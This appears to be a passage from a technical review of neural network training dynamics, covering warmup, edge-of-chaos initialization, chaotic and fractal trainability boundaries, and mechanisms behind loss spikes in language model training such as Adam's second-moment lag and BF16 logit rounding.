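The analysis also shows that warmup wastes the steps before the learning rate reaches 2/λ₀. If the rate rises linearly from zero to 8/λ₀, these steps make up a quarter of the warmup. Kalra and Barkeshli suggest starting warmup at the learning rate where the loss first rises, which can be found by a search and estimates the scale of the initial sharpness. In some cases this made warmup unnecessary.

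Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, offer an explanation of warmup that does not require catapults. They assume that the curvature is at most a linear function of how far the loss is above its minimum, and support this with theory and experiments for early training. As the loss falls, the bound on the curvature falls too, so the learning rate can safely rise. They prove that a schedule based on this bound converges faster than a fixed rate. In language and vision experiments, a one-parameter version of the schedule could match a tuned linear warmup. This explanation fits networks whose sharpness falls naturally. If a network starts flat and sharpens, the bound can still hold, but it explains less about what limits the learning rate.

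### Order and chaos in the initial weights

An older threshold applies to networks before training. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review chapter, Poole and colleagues found it in 2016 by following signals through very wide random networks. "Chaos" here describes how signals change from layer to layer, not from one training update to the next.

Suppose someone draws each weight with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width, and each bias with variance σ_b². Two similar inputs then pass through the layers, and each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by about

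χ = σ_w² × (average of the squared slope of the activation function)

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase and different inputs become indistinguishable with depth. If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase and similar inputs drift apart. Even a small departure from 1 compounds over many layers, just as the parabola's multiplier compounds over many updates. Gradients are multiplied in the same way as they pass back through the layers, so they vanish or explode. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) derived the depth to which signals can propagate and showed that it becomes infinite at χ = 1, the edge of chaos. Arbitrarily deep networks should therefore be trainable if they are initialized close enough to that edge. Kalra and Barkeshli initialized the networks for their phase diagrams at the edge.

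The formula is exact only for infinite width. Caesar (2026) calculated the correction for finite widths in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*. In a finite network the multiplier fluctuates from layer to layer, which lowers the typical product. For example, factors of 1.1 and 0.9 average 1 but multiply to 0.99. The typical network therefore needs a somewhat larger weight variance to preserve distances. For tanh networks with σ_b² = 0.05 and width N, the calculated shift in σ_w² is about 8/N. At a width of 64 this is 0.12, compared with 0.14 in simulations.

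This small shift has large effects in deep networks. At a width of 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 8 percent of its value at the output when Caesar used the infinite-width threshold, and 83 percent with the corrected one. Caesar derived an initialization rule from this result that requires no search. On two small image datasets, networks of width 64 that used the rule were slightly more accurate than those with standard initializations when shallow, and much more accurate when deep, because most of the standard rules failed at that depth. Of the thresholds in this section, this one comes closest to a true prediction before training, but it determines whether signals get through the network and does not specify the learning rate.

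### Learning rate over batch size

Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, a study led from Swansea University, combined initial variance with training noise. One axis of their map is the learning rate divided by the batch size, which they treat as a temperature, and the other is 1/σ_W, where σ_W² is the initial weight variance before division by the width. For each pair of settings they trained 100 small tanh networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, to imitate other random networks of the same shape. Only the middle weight matrix was free to change. After 100,000 updates they found three regions:

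- With a low temperature and a small initial variance, the networks learned well, and the test loss went down to about 10⁻⁷.
- With a large initial variance, most tanh units started in their flat outer ranges, where the slope is almost zero, and learning nearly stalled.
- With a temperature above about 1, the weights kept fluctuating and the networks did not learn, whatever their initial variance.

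Park and colleagues recommend the highest temperature that still lies in the first region. They derive that region's boundary with the stalled region from the activation function alone, placing it where tanh outputs change from clustering around zero to clustering near ±1, which happens once the variance of the units' inputs exceeds ½. The boundary with the noisy region depends on the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio at the end of training, so nobody can calculate it in advance.

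Park and colleagues kept the batch size at 4 and varied only the learning rate, so their data cannot show that "temperature", the ratio of learning rate to batch size, is what matters. The noisy region starts at a learning rate of about 4, and they did not measure sharpness, so ordinary instability may account for part of that boundary. In full-batch training the ratio can be tiny, but the stability limit of 2/η on sharpness still applies.

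### What a user can compute before training

Kalra and Barkeshli estimated the initial sharpness, λ₀, with 20 iterations of the standard method on 2,048 examples, or 4,096 for cross-entropy. This takes little computation compared with most training runs, and the estimate gives the scale of the learning rate. For plain SGD with squared error, learning rates below 2/λ₀ should cause no early instability, and the flattening effect begins near that value.

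Above it, λ₀ alone is only a rough guide. The learning rate at which the loss first rises, in units of 1/λ₀, differs by a factor of 13 between the two convolutional networks, and the learning rate at which training diverges differs by a factor of 2.8. The 12/λ₀ rule for ReLU networks would have been safe for both, but it would have covered only a quarter of the learning rates the deeper one could use. No formula gives these constants for a new architecture, and in deep, narrow networks they also vary with the random seed.

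A direct test is more reliable. Running ten updates at each of 60 learning rates, from the same initial weights, takes 600 updates and locates all three thresholds for the actual network, loss function and seed. Bisection needs fewer updates. However, the test covers only the initial transient. If a run does not diverge in its first ten updates, its sharpness can still rise for thousands more and reach the stability limit again, at a learning rate that looked safe at the start.

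## Chaotic training and the boundary between success and divergence

In small networks, training can alternate between success and failure as the learning rate increases near the upper end of the range, sometimes down to the smallest differences in learning rate that the computer's arithmetic can resolve. A handful of full-length runs may therefore not be enough to locate the boundary, as it would be if there were a single critical learning rate.

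### From two-step oscillation to divergence

Farid trained a transformer with a single block and a width of 32 on full batches, using 56 learning rates from 0.02 to 4 spaced about 10 percent apart. Farid ran the sweep with three seeds, each of which changed both the initial weights and the training data. For each seed, 48 of the 56 runs avoided divergence, but none of these 144 runs settled at a minimum. Their loss kept oscillating, and the oscillation became less regular as the learning rate rose.

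One measure of regularity is the correlation between consecutive losses, after subtracting the slow downward trend. A value of −1 means the loss alternates perfectly between high and low.

| Learning rate | Correlation between successive losses (range of the three seeds' medians) |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | −0.99 to −0.97 |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.95 to −0.92 |
| 0.3 to 1 | −0.74 to −0.68 |
| 1 and above, excluding diverged runs | −0.66 to −0.32 |

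The transformer goes from two-step oscillation to irregular motion to divergence, a sequence similar to the one in the double well, but Farid does not claim that it goes through period doublings. The analysis used only the last 400 losses of each run, which cannot reveal cycles longer than two updates when the loss curve is drifting.

Farid then examined 26 runs more closely, at learning rates from 0.05 to 1.6. At every point checked, two to six eigenvalues of the Hessian were above 2/η, and the sharpness was 5 to 14 percent above it. However, the curvature along the steps matched 2/η to within 0.2 percent, as Litman's formula requires on average. The sharpest direction typically turned by 86 degrees from one update to the next, because several directions had similar curvature and which of them was sharpest kept changing. A common shortcut, which starts each sharpness estimate from the previous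 sharpest direction, averaged over these directions and put the sharpness only 2 to 7 percent above 2/η.

These runs were at most weakly chaotic. Over two updates, the distance between neighboring trajectories changed on average by a factor between 0.9998 and 1.019. The upper value corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.009 per update, at which a small difference would take roughly 1,500 updates to grow a millionfold.

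Near the upper end of the range, the outcomes were much harder to predict. One seed diverged at a rate of 1.68 but trained at 2.47, and it diverged at three of the four rates just below 2.47. Another seed also had mixed outcomes between 1.5 and 2.5. In the sweep, the remaining seed trained at every rate up to 1.85 and diverged at every rate from 2.04 upward. In the closer examination, it also diverged at 1.6, between two rates that had trained in the sweep. The runs in the closer examination continued for several hundred extra updates, which may have contributed, but a clean boundary on a coarse grid is weak evidence that no failures lie between the points.

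### Lyapunov exponents from nearly identical runs

A more direct way to measure chaos is to train a second copy of the network from slightly different initial weights and track the distance between the two. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) did this in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, using an 83-weight network that classified iris flowers. They shifted each initial weight by at most 10⁻⁸ and trained with full-batch gradient descent.

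At η = 0.01, the copies drifted apart slowly and irregularly, with no exponential growth, and their loss curves coincided. At η = 1, the distance between them grew exponentially early in training, with an average exponent of about 0.33 per update, enough to enlarge a difference 100-million-fold in 56 updates. This average excludes about a tenth of the starting points, which showed no clear exponential growth. The loss still fell close to zero. At η = 5, the network learned very little, and its loss switched between a nearly repeating three-step cycle and irregular bursts.

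*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) applied the method to MNIST with a network of 64 hidden units. The average exponent became clearly positive between η = 1 and η = 10. At η = 10 it was 0.68, so the distance almost doubled with each update for about 30 updates, then leveled off.

Jiménez-González and colleagues also counted the updates needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on test images. Training was fastest at η ≈ 7.5, close to the value at which nearly all starting points began to show exponential separation. The pattern held on the iris data and CIFAR-10, with other activation functions, with a weight penalty, and in deeper and convolutional networks. They conclude that mild chaos speeds up learning by making gradient descent explore more widely.

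The experiments show that chaos and fast training occur at the same learning rates, but not that one causes the other. A larger rate moves the weights farther per update, which speeds training until instability starts to undo the gains. This would put the fastest rate near the onset of instability even if chaos contributed nothing. Testing the causal claim would require changing the amount of chaos at a fixed learning rate. The accuracy targets were also low, at 30 percent for CIFAR-10, so the results concern early progress and not the quality of the finished network.

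Jiménez-González and colleagues suggest using bisection to find the onset of chaos before the main run. The search takes only the first few dozen updates at each learning rate, but it runs them for several copies of each of several starting points. The search has to be repeated for each new setup. The value of 7.5, for example, comes from networks whose initial weights had a variance of 1 regardless of layer width, which is unusually large for MNIST's 784 inputs.

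Their exponents are far larger than Farid's. The studies used different networks, and they also measured different stages of training. Farid measured the end of long runs, while the other two studies measured the beginning. Jiménez-González and colleagues describe the early chaos as transient and find that the sharpness later settles near 2/η. A run may therefore be very sensitive in its first few dozen updates and almost neutral afterward. By then, two copies that started close together can be far apart, even if both reach a low loss.

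In Kong and Tao's model of a landscape with fine ripples, the exponent is approximately a constant plus ln(η/ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is the scale of the ripples. Each tenfold increase in the learning rate adds about 2.3 to the exponent, so sensitivity keeps growing well beyond its onset.

### Maps of the boundary

Farid's 56 points are too few to show how intricate the boundary is. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped it in far more detail for a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights. The two axes of each map were the learning rates of the input and output layers. Each map covered a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 settings, or about 16.8 million training runs, most of them 500 updates long. Sohl-Dickstein then zoomed in on part of the boundary, doubling the magnification about 50 times.

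New islands and filaments of success and failure kept appearing along the boundary at finer scales, across more than ten orders of magnitude. A shape with such detail at every scale is a fractal. In principle, the final loss of a tanh network after 500 updates is a smooth function of the learning rates, so the boundary must become smooth at some tiny scale. In these experiments, rounding errors in 64-bit numbers became visible before that scale was reached.

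The fractal dimension measures how intricate the boundary is. One way to estimate it is to cover the boundary with square boxes and count them. Halving the size of the boxes doubles the count for a smooth curve, which has dimension 1, and quadruples it for a filled area, which has dimension 2. Sohl-Dickstein's estimates ranged from 1.17 to 1.98 across six kinds of experiment, which included training ReLU and linear networks, training on a single example, and mapping the boundary with the mean of the initial weights on one axis. The estimate was 1.55 for training with minibatches of 16 examples, and Sohl-Dickstein was surprised that the minibatch noise did not blur the fine structure.

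The test for success was lenient. According to Torkamandi's *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a run passed if the average of its last 20 losses was below its initial loss, so even one that had learned almost nothing could pass. Sohl-Dickstein also chose the regions by hand and notes that parts of the boundary are not fractal. For instance, if the input layer's learning rate is very small, only the output layer trains, which amounts to linear regression with an ordinary stability limit.

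### What the dimension means for a forecast

A setting is uncertain if its outcome can't be predicted because another setting within a distance δ has a different outcome. *Basins of Attraction* (2025), which covers the same problem for starting points of dynamical systems, credits Grebogi and colleagues with the rule for how fast the uncertain share of settings shrinks with δ. On a map with two axes and a boundary of dimension D, the share is proportional to δ^(2 − D).

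| Dimension D | Reduction in the uncertain share from ten times more precision | Precision needed to cut the uncertain share tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smooth curve) | 10-fold | 10 times |
| 1.17 | 6.8-fold | 16 times |
| 1.55 | 2.8-fold | 167 times |
| 1.98 | 1.05-fold | 10⁵⁰ times |

Practitioners can set a learning rate precisely, so in practice δ represents the difference between a test run and the run it is meant to predict. With a smooth boundary, reducing that difference is well worth the effort. At D = 1.98 it hardly helps, and a successful test near the boundary is little evidence that even a slightly different setting will work.

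The rule gives how fast the uncertain share shrinks, but not how large it is. If the intricate zone takes up a thousandth of the map, the outcome is predictable on the other 99.9 percent, whatever the dimension.

### Where the fine structure comes from

A single weight can produce a fractal boundary. In *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, Liu (2024) studied the loss x² + a cos(2πx/w), a parabola with ripples of height a and wavelength w. Liu ran 1,000 updates from x = 1 at each of up to 2³² learning rates between 0 and 1.5. Two runs with slightly different learning rates reach slightly different weights, but the ripples can make the slopes at those weights very different, after which the runs differ completely.

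The boundary's intricacy depended on a/w², which Liu calls the roughness. The boundary was an ordinary threshold when the roughness was below about 1/(2π²), or 0.05, and fractal when it was higher. Above the same value, the ripples make the loss non-convex, meaning that it curves downward in places.

With a = 0.2 and w = 0.1, the boundary had a dimension of 0.996, close to the maximum of 1 on a single axis. Even so, any learning rate below 1, the parabola's own stability limit, avoided failure. The slope of the ripples never exceeds 2πa/w, while the slope of the parabola grows with distance from its minimum, so at these learning rates the parabola eventually pulls the weight back.

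Liu also multiplied the parabola by 1 + a cos(2πx/w), which makes the ripples grow with distance from the minimum. This boundary had a lower dimension, 0.84, but failures occurred at learning rates as low as 0.2, so the dimension is a poor measure of how much of the learning-rate range is dangerous.

Non-convexity does not guarantee a fractal boundary. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved this for a non-convex loss that measures how far the product of two weight vectors, u·v, is from a target y. With the loss ½(u·v − y)² and S = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² at the start, the critical learning rate for almost every starting point is

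η* = min{ 1/|y|, 8 / (S + √(S² − 16y(u·v − y))) }

The run converges to a minimum at learning rates below η* but not above it, so the formula predicts exactly, before any training, whether the run will succeed. For a target of zero, the formula reduces to 4/S, the upper end of the catapult range in the model of Lewkowycz and colleagues. For single weights u = 3 and v = 0.4 and a target of 1, it gives η* = 0.44.

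Near the edge of the convergent region, arbitrarily small changes in the starting weights can lead to minima with very different weights and sharpness. All these minima have zero loss and the same product u·v, so the final loss is still predictable. The number of distinguishable trajectories at least triples with each additional update. Hofmann's double well is a simple example of such growth, because at η = 2 each update is equivalent to tripling an angle and possibly flipping a sign.

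Adding weight decay makes the boundary between convergence and divergence fractal. Its shape comes from a self-similar curve with an estimated dimension of 1.249. Liang and Montúfar attribute this to folding. The update map stretches a region and lays it over itself several times, so the boundary contains smaller copies of itself. Weight decay barely moves the stability limit, but in this model it removes the simple rule for predicting which runs diverge. The proofs extend to larger matrices only for certain starting points, and the evidence for deep ReLU networks is experimental.

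### A small language model

Torkamandi looked for the same structure in a decoder-only transformer, the type of network that generates text one piece at a time. The model had 95,973 weights and learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, using Adam and batches of 256. The map's axes were the learning rate of the attention layers, which relate different positions in the text, and the learning rate of the rest of the model.

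Torkamandi divided all losses by the first one and used a stricter test for success. The average loss over the last 5 percent of updates had to be below 0.4 and at least 0.1 lower than the average over the first 5 percent, with a variance below 0.01. The maps show a stable region surrounded by an intricate border. Torkamandi measured dimensions of about 1.97, 1.82 and 1.56 for three parts of this border.

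This test's boundary differs from the one between bounded and diverging loss. One model that failed the test produced mostly common short words such as "the" and "that", so it had learned something, but not enough to pass. The highest dimensions are also ambiguous, because box counting would give a value close to 2 even if success and failure were scattered at random over the grid. A dimension of 1.97 therefore shows that outcomes are unpredictable at that resolution, but is weak evidence for a particular fractal shape.

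The finest maps used learning rates about 10⁻¹¹ apart. Many training programs store numbers with only about seven significant digits, so they might round such rates to the same value. Torkamandi also kept the initial weights and data fixed and had too little computing power to test larger models. No one knows whether the border looks similar in models with billions of weights.

### How much room the boundary leaves

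Liu questions whether fractal boundaries matter in practice, since people are unlikely to hit one that occupies a very narrow range. Farid's sweep supports this view for one small model. Outcomes were mixed only at learning rates between about 1.5 and 2.5. All 45 rates below 1.5 trained successfully with every seed, even though sharpness was at or above the stability limit of 2/η. Avoiding the mixed zone therefore does not require staying below that limit. A rate of 0.75 would be half the rate at which the mixed zone begins, but would need perhaps twice as many updates as a run at 1.5.

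However, good tuning tends to reduce that margin. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings are typically near the edge of instability, so a search for the fastest or most accurate run moves toward the region where outcomes are hardest to predict. The problem is worst for methods that tune settings automatically by following the slope of the final loss, because near a fractal boundary this slope changes so erratically that it gives little guidance.

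A single successful run also doesn't show how close its learning rate is to one that diverges. Farid's run at 2.47 trained even though most of the rates just below it diverged. A rate is a safer choice if training succeeds with several seeds, both at that rate and at others from about half to twice as large. Testing this is practical for a small network, but not for a model whose training budget covers only one full run.

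## Causes of loss spikes in language model training

Loss spikes that look alike on a training curve can have different consequences. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on biological sequences and text, whose loss jumped several times. Each time, the loss returned to its earlier path within a few updates, and the loss on held-out data was about the same before and after. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2026) describes MIST, a family of transformers trained on molecules written as text, whose loss never recovered after a spike. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) covers four language models of 7 to 546 billion parameters. The largest recovered from most of its spikes within about a dozen updates, while the two smallest showed no explosive divergence.

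At least four mechanisms can produce such jumps, and a setting that controls one may have no effect on another.

### Adam's lagging second moment

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that ν, Adam's running average of the squared gradient, can cause spikes by itself. They trained a single weight on the loss ½x², whose curvature is 1 everywhere, so gradient descent is stable at any learning rate below 2. With Adam, the loss fell steadily and then shot up, even at learning rates far below 2.

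The preconditioned sharpness here is 1/√ν, and Adam's limit at β₁ = 0.9 is 38/η, so the weight becomes unstable when η/√ν exceeds 38. As the weight nears the minimum, the gradient shrinks, ν shrinks after it, and η/√ν rises. In the experiments, the spike began when this ratio was close to 38 at every learning rate. A smaller learning rate only delays the instability, because √ν has to fall further before the ratio reaches 38. Bai and colleagues also prove, for β₁ = 0, that decaying the learning rate as a power of time, with an exponent between −1 and 0, cannot keep the run stable if β₂ is close enough to 1.

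With β₁ = 0 the limit on η/√ν is 2, and the whole cycle is short enough to follow by hand:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − η/√νₜ)xₜ

νₜ₊₁ = β₂νₜ + (1 − β₂)xₜ²

Take η = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.8, and start with x and ν both equal to 1:

| Update | Size of x | √ν | η/√ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.38 | 1.31 |
| 14 | 0.00000002 | 0.24 | 2.04 |
| 20 | 0.0000005 | 0.13 | 3.99 |
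| 25 | 0.0005 | 0.07 | 6.97 |
| 28 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 9.59 |
| 30 | 6.7 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 31 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.16 |

Bai and colleagues divide the cycle into five stages, which fit this example as follows:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. The gradient becomes negligible, and ν shrinks by 20 percent per update.
3. At update 14 the ratio passes 2 and x starts to grow, but ν keeps shrinking.
4. After update 28 the gradient is large enough to make ν rise.
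5. By update 30 the ratio is back below 2 and the loss falls again, from a peak 44 times its starting value.

The delay in the third stage turns a small instability into a spike. ν can rise only when the squared gradient is larger than ν. At update 14 the gradient, which here equals x, is about ten million times smaller than √ν, so it must grow for 14 more updates before ν rises. The closer β₂ is to 1, the more slowly ν falls, and the further the gradient can drop below √ν.

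In one run by Bai and colleagues, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the ratio passed 38 at update 782, but ν kept shrinking until update 845. At the rate of decay set by β₂, the ratio would have reached about 52 by then, and at that level a deviation triples with every update. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, ν followed the gradient closely and the weight only oscillated near the limit. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues had already observed that growing oscillations raise ν and so restore stability. This correction sometimes comes too late to prevent a spike because ν lags behind the gradient.

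Bai and colleagues trained a transformer language model with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), and its loss also spiked less often as they lowered β₂ from 0.999. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) reports the same effect in models that match images with text. The loss of these image-text models spiked more often with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. But lowering β₂ too far slowed training.

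Another remedy is to raise ε, the small constant that Adam adds to √ν. When Bai and colleagues raised ε to 0.1 just as a spike began in a small network trained at η = 0.02, the spike disappeared. An ε of 0.1 caps the preconditioned sharpness at ten times the ordinary sharpness, however small ν becomes. Using a large ε from the start can slow training.

### Curvature along the gradient as a predictor

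With many weights, the preconditioned sharpness can exceed its limit for some time before the loss rises, because the gradient may hardly point in the unstable direction. Bai and colleagues therefore measure the curvature along the gradient, after Adam's rescaling, and compare that with the limit:

λ_grad = gᵀĤg / ‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient and Ĥ is the rescaled Hessian. For gradient descent, this is the batch-sharpness formula applied to a single batch, so the condition λ_grad > 2/η is nearly equivalent to the rise in loss it is meant to predict.

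For Adam, the curvature along the gradient, λ_grad, is more informative, since the actual step also depends on older gradients. In a network trained on a 50-dimensional function, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded its limit at update 179. λ_grad exceeded the limit at update 184, when the spike began, and the curvature along the actual step did so only afterward. In a smaller network, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded the limit at ten points, but only seven spikes occurred, and λ_grad was also above the limit for all seven.

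Minibatch noise at times pushes λ_grad briefly above the limit without causing harm. For a 10-million-parameter transformer, Bai and colleagues therefore counted only crossings that lasted three consecutive updates, and this rule matched all seven spikes in the run. But the rule uses the value of λ_grad one update ahead, so during training it could confirm a spike only after it had happened. This makes it better suited to identifying the mechanism than to giving an early warning. Most of the measurements used full-batch gradients, and the largest model tested had 187 million parameters.

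Crossing the limit also does not determine how the spike will affect the network. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer on 1,800 sequences and compared its training and test losses around each spike. After some spikes the test loss fell quickly, which suggests that the network had escaped overfitting. After others the test loss stopped improving while the training loss kept falling, and in the worst case neither loss recovered. The curvature along the gradient had passed the limit in all of these cases, and no one has found a way to predict which outcome will follow.

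### Growing attention scores

In a transformer's attention layers, each position in the text has a query vector q and a key vector k, both with d entries. The score between two positions is q·k/√d, where q comes from one position and k from the other. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

If two positions have attention scores that differ by 1, the softmax gives them weights of 73 and 27 percent. If the difference grows to 10, one position gets 99.995 percent. The entropy, which measures how evenly the weight is spread, falls from 0.58 to 0.0005. This is called entropy collapse. The slope of the softmax also falls, from 0.20 to 0.00005, so almost no gradient reaches the scores and training can hardly reverse the collapse.

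Growing scores can contribute to an ordinary instability before that point. A score is the product of a query and a key, much like the output of the two-weight network in the catapult example, so longer key vectors make it more sensitive to changes in the query weights. This raises the curvature and can push a run toward its stability limit. The score at which training becomes unstable depends on the rest of the network and on the learning rate.

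The usual remedy for instability caused by large attention scores is query-key normalization, which rescales every query and key to a fixed length before multiplying them. If that length is √d, where d is the dimension of the vectors, no score can exceed √d (8 for d = 64) unless learned scale factors enlarge it. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, used this normalization in all their runs to remove attention scores as a source of instability. Spikes still occurred, but they originated elsewhere in the network.

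### Output logits and late divergence

A language model's last layer, the output head, stores a vector eᵢ for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of eᵢ with the network's final internal vector h is the token's logit zᵢ. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities, loss and gradients don't change. In exact arithmetic, it would therefore be harmless if all the logits drifted together, at least without weight decay.

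Adam causes the average logit to drift. The gradient for token vector eᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The pᵢ and the yᵢ each add up to 1, so the gradients of all the token vectors add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average token vector where it is. Adam divides each gradient by a different √ν, so the results no longer add up to zero. For example, gradients of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9 add up to zero, but dividing them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 gives 1, 3 and −1, which add up to 3. Over many updates the average token vector moves, and the average logit moves with it.

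The drift does harm because computers round numbers. Most large runs use BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Chen and colleagues give the example of two tokens with logits 0 and 1, which have probabilities of 27 and 73 percent. Subtracting 1,025 from both logits should not change the probabilities, but BF16 rounds both −1,025 and −1,024 to −1,024, so each token ends up with a probability of 50 percent. Once the average logit is 100 to 250 times the spread between logits, the rounding steps are about as large as the differences between tokens.

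Chen and colleagues trained transformers of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, mostly at unusually high learning rates to bring out instabilities. Two runs of a 404-million-parameter model on 96 billion tokens had nearly identical losses for most of training. Then the loss of the run with the higher learning rate turned upward and kept rising. They call this failure a time-bomb spike. It is especially wasteful because it happens after the run has used most of its compute, and a shorter test run can end before any sign of it appears.

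To test whether rounding was responsible, they varied the precision of the output head alone in a 28-million-parameter model. "Mixed" precision, the common choice, calculates in BF16 but stores the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format. The table shows how many of five seeds failed:

| Peak learning rate | BF16 for storage and calculation | Mixed | FP32 for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
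| 0.003 | 4 | 0 | not tested |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0 | not tested |
| 0.03 | 5 | 2 | not tested |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Coarser rounding thus made runs fail at learning rates at least ten times lower. The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but none of those runs failed within the 16 billion tokens of training, which is strong evidence that logit growth alone did not cause the failures. With mixed precision and a learning rate of 0.03, whether a run survived depended on the seed. The thresholds in the table also depend on settings other than the learning rate. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, longer training made the failure more severe, smaller batches made it happen earlier, and weight decay delayed it. All the runs used β₂ = 0.95, which is low enough to count as a remedy for Adam's lag.

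Rounding can also cause problems in other parts of a network. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a large language model, attributes most of the model's spikes to insufficient precision and to outliers in its internal values. Calculating the model's position encodings in BF16 caused noticeably more spikes, particularly early in training.

### Remedies for logit growth

The most direct remedy is to run the output head in FP32, but that is slow and doubles the memory for what is often the largest array in training. Chen and colleagues compared three cheaper ones:

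- z-loss adds a small penalty, proportional to (log Σ exp zᵢ)², that keeps the overall level of the logits near zero.
- μ-centering subtracts the average token vector from every token vector after each update.
- SGD with momentum replaces Adam in the output head only, so the gradients stay balanced and the drift never starts.

At a learning rate of 0.1, all three remedies prevented late divergence with every seed and kept the rounding error small. Chen and colleagues suggest that they work by limiting this error. The precision experiment is better evidence that rounding causes the divergence, because the remedies also limit the logits, which would reduce the rounding error even if that error were harmless.

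A harder comparison used networks without learned scale factors in their normalization layers. These networks suffer from fast spikes, in which the loss shoots up within a few updates and often recovers. The table gives the final held-out loss of the 404-million-parameter model, with an asterisk for runs that never recovered:

| Remedy | η = 0.1 | η = 0.21 | η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AdamW throughout) | 3.295 | 11.006* | 28.241* |
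| μ-centering | 3.172 | 5.144* | 7.115* |
| z-loss | 3.161 | 3.289 | 6.588* |
| SGD with momentum of 0.99 in the head | 3.186 | 3.169 | 3.167 |

SGD's advantage is that it works across a wide range of learning rates. At each remedy's best rate, z-loss would do just as well. SGD also needs its own tuning, and it learned more slowly than the other remedies when the head's weights were in BF16. Adding the learned scale factors was enough to prevent the fast spikes. In five pairs of runs with matching seeds, every run without the factors spiked and every run with them was smooth.

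Chen and colleagues caution that their high learning rates may produce different spikes from those in large production runs.

### Heavy-tailed data

Engineers often respond to a spike by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches that preceded the spike. This can get a run past the spike, but several findings suggest that bad examples are rarely the underlying cause. When Chen and colleagues skipped high-loss batches and restored the optimizer's earlier state, the fast spikes came back a little later. At the peak of one spike, the loss on a single prediction fell from 610 to 12.7 when they replaced the preceding word with a comma. Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, trained a transformer twice on the same data in the same order but from different initial weights, and the two runs spiked at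 different times.

Tian and Paquette attribute loss spikes to the statistics of the data as a whole. They studied a linear regression on random combinations of many inputs, where the ith input has a standard deviation of i^(−α). With 20,000 inputs, the largest accounts for less than 1 percent of the total variance when α = 0.3 and 53 percent when α = 0.9. As they raised the learning rate toward divergence, the loss did not spike with α = 0.3 but spiked repeatedly with α = 0.9, under both SGD and Adam.

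The spikes in this model come from minibatch noise. The loss is exactly quadratic, so neither self-stabilization nor changes in curvature can cause them. When thousands of directions contribute about equally to the loss, their fluctuations average out and the loss follows a smooth curve. If a few directions have far higher curvature than the rest, the loss jumps whenever random motion carries the weights along one of them. For α above 0.5, making the model larger does not remove the spikes.

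For SGD with small batches of size B, Tian and Paquette give the learning rate at which the model diverges:

(1/B) Σᵢ ηλᵢ/(2 − ηλᵢ) = 1

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The limit depends on all of them, so it can be far below 2 divided by the largest one. With 1,000 equal eigenvalues λ and B = 4, the limit is about 0.008/λ instead of 2/λ. Large spikes occur when the learning rate is just below the limit, so in this model a run can spike without crossing any threshold.

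To see whether the idea applies to language models, Tian and Paquette trained a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and made it spike by raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999. They took checkpoints from update 21,000 and simulated the next 1,500 updates of six layers, treating each layer as a random regression model. The simulations showed clear bumps at the higher β₂ and were smoother at the lower one. The simulations did not predict the timing of spikes correctly, since both spiking runs had bumps in simulation but only one spiked during the next thousand updates.

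The simulation takes about five seconds per layer on an ordinary processor. Measuring its inputs took up to 1.7 hours on 32 specialized chips, compared with 40 hours for training. The simulation leaves out most of what happens during a spike. The part of the loss change that depends on the slope was about 20 times as large as the part the simulation covers, and it changed in ways that a separate quadratic model of each layer cannot reproduce. Tian and Paquette also found that the eigenvalues were more unequal in the spiking runs, but they do not know how β₂ causes this.

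### A field report from chemistry models

Wadell and colleagues tested a long list of suspected causes when MIST's loss began to jump and stay high:

| Change | Effect on the spikes |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 layers | no spikes |
| Smaller batches | earlier spikes |
| Much lower learning rate | no spikes, but slower training and a higher final loss |
| More weight decay | later spikes |
| FP32 instead of mixed precision | none |
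| Different order of the training data | none |
| Different supercomputers | none |

Lowering β₂ and moving the normalization step to the start of each block solved the problem. The final models used β₂ = 0.997, which is still high by the standards of language models.

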